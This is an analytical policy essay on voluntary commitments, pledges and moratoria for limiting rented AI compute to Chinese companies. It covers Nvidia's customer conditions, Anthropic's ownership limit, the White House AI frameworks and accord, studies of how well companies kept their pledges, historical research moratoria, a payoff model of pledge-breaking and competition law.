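Voluntary commitments take four forms. A company can adopt its own policy, which it is free to drop. Competitors can jointly pledge to follow the same practice. Companies can also negotiate a pledge with a government, which announces it but cannot legally enforce it. The fourth form is a moratorium, a time-limited agreement to stop an activity, and a government may back it with orders or money.

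| Form | What it could do about rented compute | Time to start | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Refuse customers with Chinese owners | Days | The company |
| Joint industry pledge | Set one standard for checking and reporting large customers | Months, because competitors have to agree on a text | Any member that leaves |
| Pledge to a government | Report large training runs to an agency | Weeks or months | The company, or a new administration that loses interest |
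| Moratorium | Stop new rentals above a limit until a rule is ready | Days, if the main providers agree | The first large provider to resume |

### Nvidia's conditions for its customers

Nvidia can restrict rentals more effectively than any other company, because cloud providers depend on it for their next chips. In July 2026 it drew up a list of approved buyers in Asia and checked customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan more strictly. More than half of its previous customers there failed to qualify, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). Those customers can reapply if they make changes.

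*Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a new Nvidia condition, applied only to new contracts, that cloud providers sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The Financial Times cited five people familiar with the matter, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

Nvidia's sales staff reportedly gave the instruction orally, so providers have no text to consult. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the limit as a revenue threshold, but Chinese customers' share of a provider's revenue can differ a great deal from their share of its chips. If a provider rents 6,000 chips to Chinese companies at $1.50 an hour and 4,000 to other customers at $2.50, the Chinese companies have 60% of the chips but bring in only 47% of the revenue.

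A percentage limit also lets large providers rent out far more than the remote access rule's fixed limit. Nvidia's condition is broader than that rule in other ways. *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), a summary of the same Financial Times story by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the condition applies to customers worldwide. If so, it covers data centres in the United States, which the remote access rule leaves out. It also seems to have no exception for recommender systems.

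A Singapore group complained that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, and that strict enforcement would hurt business. The group has an interest in saying so, and bankers in Malaysia reported that same month that demand for data centres exceeded supply. Sputnik also reports that in October 2026 a system of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $600,000 on the international market and $2.8 million in China. A provider that lost its Chinese tenants could therefore make far more by selling its machines to a smuggler than by finding new tenants.

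Nvidia did not act entirely by choice. Constantin attributes the July list to pressure from the US government, and the 51% condition became public thirteen days before BIS displayed the remote access rule. Nvidia may have hoped to make that rule milder or unnecessary. The condition shows that one supplier can do a lot quickly, but that people outside the company can check very little of it.

### Anthropic's ownership limit

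A cloud provider could copy Anthropic's policy on customers, although Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and does not rent out chips. Anthropic already refused to serve certain countries, including China, but its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that companies from those countries had kept getting access, for example through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Since September 2025 it has therefore refused any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the organisation operates.

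This test resembles the ultimate-parent test in US export rules but can give a different result. If two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30% of a Singapore start-up, the start-up may have no Chinese parent under those rules. Anthropic's wording appears to combine the two stakes, which would bar the start-up. A customer with a 49% Chinese owner passes the percentage test, but Anthropic also claims the right to refuse companies whose ownership subjects them to Chinese control in some other way.

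Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. The ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $5 billion, so a loss of $250 million would have been about 5%. The same policy would ruin a data centre in Johor that earns half its income from Chinese tenants.

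Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the policy, because it worried that Chinese companies would use distillation to build competing models from its own. Cloud providers don't have this worry, because a customer that trains a model on their chips rarely becomes a rival in renting chips. Providers are therefore less likely than model developers to adopt ownership limits without pressure.

### Pledges to governments

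In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the three largest cloud businesses, signed. But the commitments concern the models that companies develop, and do not include checking or reporting the customers that rent chips from cloud providers.

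At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made further commitments to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the signatories included three Chinese developers: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Unlike any American law, such a pledge could apply to a Chinese company's model wherever the company rented the chips. However, eight signatories, including all three Chinese developers, had not published a framework.

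President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a different kind of scheme. Introducing it in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials are to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

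The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and officials had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). They narrowly missed the deadline. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the tests or a starting date. It still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

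Companies had begun submitting models before the framework was finished. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late June, OpenAI, Google and others were taking part and the White House was urging Meta to join. The companies had reason to cooperate, because ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic the letter that forced it to withdraw two models.

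This scheme would do little about rented compute even if every developer joined. The government first sees a model when its developer offers it, usually after training. Cloud providers could tell officials about a large training run in its first week, even if the developer would never volunteer, but the framework gives them no such role.

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data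 centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Although Nvidia signed the accord, the four layers apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, not to chip sales. The regular meetings would be a natural place to agree on a standard for renting out chips if the large cloud companies took part, but Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

### How well companies kept their promises

The most thorough study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

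The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Nvidia scored 50% and Apple 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its weights well and have good security reasons not to disclose how. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because many made no such products and passed automatically. Scores on a pledge about rented compute would have the same problem if they included companies that rent out no chips.

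The questions about sharing information are the most relevant to reporting large customers. Every company belonged to a forum for exchanging information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Joining a forum is easy, while a company that tells officials about its own or a customer's secret work could lose business. A pledge to share information about rentals would therefore probably lead companies to join forums but report little.

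The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did, because nobody measured their practices before they signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues think the first group's existing practices probably fitted the commitments better.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the written promises that followed the Seoul summit, scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Many of the criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

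These scores measure the companies' promises rather than their conduct, and the standard is high for a young industry. But a framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve would score 54%, so most companies could promise far more by adopting provisions that others already have. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it nearly impossible to establish that a company broke a commitment.

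An outside reviewer can help only if a company's voluntary commitment is specific enough to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares grading a company directly on each commitment with first turning the commitments into specific internal controls. For a cloud provider, one control might be that nobody can activate more than 758 H100s for a customer until a named employee has recorded the customer's ultimate parent company. A reviewer could take 50 contracts above that threshold and check whether each has this record.

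Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each type of company and open to public verification. For rented compute, this would mean a commitment written only for cloud providers. Each provider could promise to publish the total chip-hours it rented each quarter to customers with Chinese parent companies, without naming them. Four American providers refused to give ChinaTalk even their percentages, so publishing totals would be progress.

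### Three moratoria

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI less than four months later.

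The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 named no compute limit and no one to check compliance. Cloud providers could have set a limit and enforced it by refusing to rent out clusters above a certain size. A few weeks later, the institute recommended regulating access to computing power. But the largest providers were also developing AI or investing in companies that did, so a pause would have cost them rental income and held back their own AI projects or investments.

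Biologists had more success in the 1970s with a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. No scientist is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment.

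No government had ordered this moratorium, but it had strong official support. Most of the researchers depended on public money, and Britain's Medical Research Council told its own scientists to comply. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that became a condition of its grants. The moratorium lasted about seven months and left scientists free to do most other research. Few of them could have made money by breaking it.

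In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals. It asked researchers with existing or private funding to pause voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects and later allowed ten of them to continue. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government had a new process for reviewing such projects. The government could enforce this moratorium only on research it paid for.

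| Moratorium | State backing | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Support from public funders, but no legal order | About 7 months | Wide compliance, then guidelines |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | The government withheld its own money | 38 months | Some projects stopped, others received exemptions |
| AI training pause, 2023 | None | 6 months requested | No leading laboratory joined |

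For rented compute, the most useful moratorium would be a short one in the weeks before a new rule takes effect. Customers who expect a limit have an incentive to sign large contracts quickly, and providers can then argue that the rule should exempt existing contracts. Governments could ask the main providers to sign no new contracts above the expected limit for 90 days. Like the NIH, they could use public money to support the request, in this case by withholding public cloud contracts from providers that refused.

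### When breaking a pledge pays

Alder, Birch and Cedar are three invented cloud providers. Each makes a profit of $100 million a year from its ordinary customers. Chinese AI developers would bring in another $60 million a year, split equally among the providers that accepted them. All three have pledged to refuse this business.

The table gives Alder's first-year profit in millions of dollars. In each cell, the first figure is for keeping the pledge and the second is for breaking it.

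| What Birch and Cedar do | No consequence | Licensing for all three after six months | Licensing only for those that broke the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the pledge | 100 or 160 | 100 or 90 | 100 or 90 |
| One breaks it | 100 or 130 | 60 or 75 | 100 or 75 |
| Both break it | 100 or 120 | 60 or 70 | 100 or 70 |

If providers face no consequences for breaking the pledge, Alder always gains by breaking it. Even if all three providers break it, each makes $120 million, which is more than they make by keeping it. The pledge may benefit the public, but it only costs the companies money.

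Now suppose the government threatens to respond to any breach with a licensing rule for all three providers. The rule would take effect six months later, end their Chinese business, and cost each of them $80 million a year in delayed orders. If Alder alone broke the pledge, it would earn $30 million from Chinese customers in the first half of the year and lose $40 million in the second, so it does better to keep the pledge. But if Birch has already broken it, the rule is coming anyway and Alder might as well take its share of the business first, so the threat works only while the providers trust one another to keep the pledge.

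The government also has to be able to carry out its threat quickly. Over the first year alone, Alder would gain by breaking the pledge if the rule took more than about seven months to arrive. After promising a new chip rule, BIS took eighteen months to issue the remote access rule. A government that relies on a threat should therefore draft the rule in advance.

Exempting providers that keep the pledge removes their need to trust one another. Alder then makes $100 million by refusing the business and at most $90 million by accepting it, whatever the others do. Large enough fines can achieve the same result. A provider that is the only one to break the pledge gains $60 million, so if the chance of discovery is one in two, the fine has to exceed $120 million. Nvidia could do comparable damage to a provider by refusing to sell it the next generation of chips, which makes Nvidia's 51% condition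 more credible than most voluntary commitments.

### Competition law

In the United States, a single company can usually choose its customers, although a company as dominant as Nvidia has less freedom. An agreement among competitors is legally riskier. If Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed to turn away the same customers or hold back supply, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott or output restriction.

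Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that harm from competition itself could not justify the ban. A pledge by cloud providers to run the same ownership checks would be much safer legally than a pledge to refuse the same customers, because each provider would still decide for itself whom to serve.

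The government can also sponsor a joint pledge as a voluntary agreement for national defence under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that follow the agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 for an agreement on medical supplies. Officials have to supervise the discussions, and the attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. This process is slower than adopting a company policy but could still be faster than passing a statute.

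This protection would not help a company in China. Since 2020 the Chinese commerce ministry has had rules for blacklisting foreign companies that discriminate against Chinese ones or break off normal business with them. A provider that voluntarily refuses Chinese customers can't argue that American law required it to. Asked about Nvidia's 51% condition, the Chinese foreign ministry said it hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment", Stan reports.

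### Do pledges delay regulation?

Critics argue that companies make promises to avoid laws, and the September 2026 accord is good evidence for this. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that the signing came amid growing calls for tighter controls. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's most important results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

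The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. The commitments may have reduced the pressure for one, but Congress has also been slow on issues where companies promised nothing, such as chip rental, which it has been considering since at least 2024.

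Elsewhere, pledges have led to laws. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both require the largest developers to have safety frameworks of the kind companies promised in Seoul. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The law firm Skadden writes in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the June 2026 scheme could also become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The September accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

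A strong argument for voluntary pledges on rented compute is that they can take effect quickly. Nvidia could apply its condition to its next contract, and BIS still issued its rule two weeks later. A provider that had already sorted its customers by nationality for Nvidia would have had much of the information it needed to comply with BIS.

A law based on a pledge can also have the pledge's faults. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would violate a framework under SB 53, since companies write the frameworks themselves, often vaguely. A company that expects fines for breaking its promises also has a reason to promise less. Governments can limit both problems by asking providers for a few exact figures, such as chip-hours by ultimate parent company, and by setting a date when a legal duty to report them will replace the pledge.
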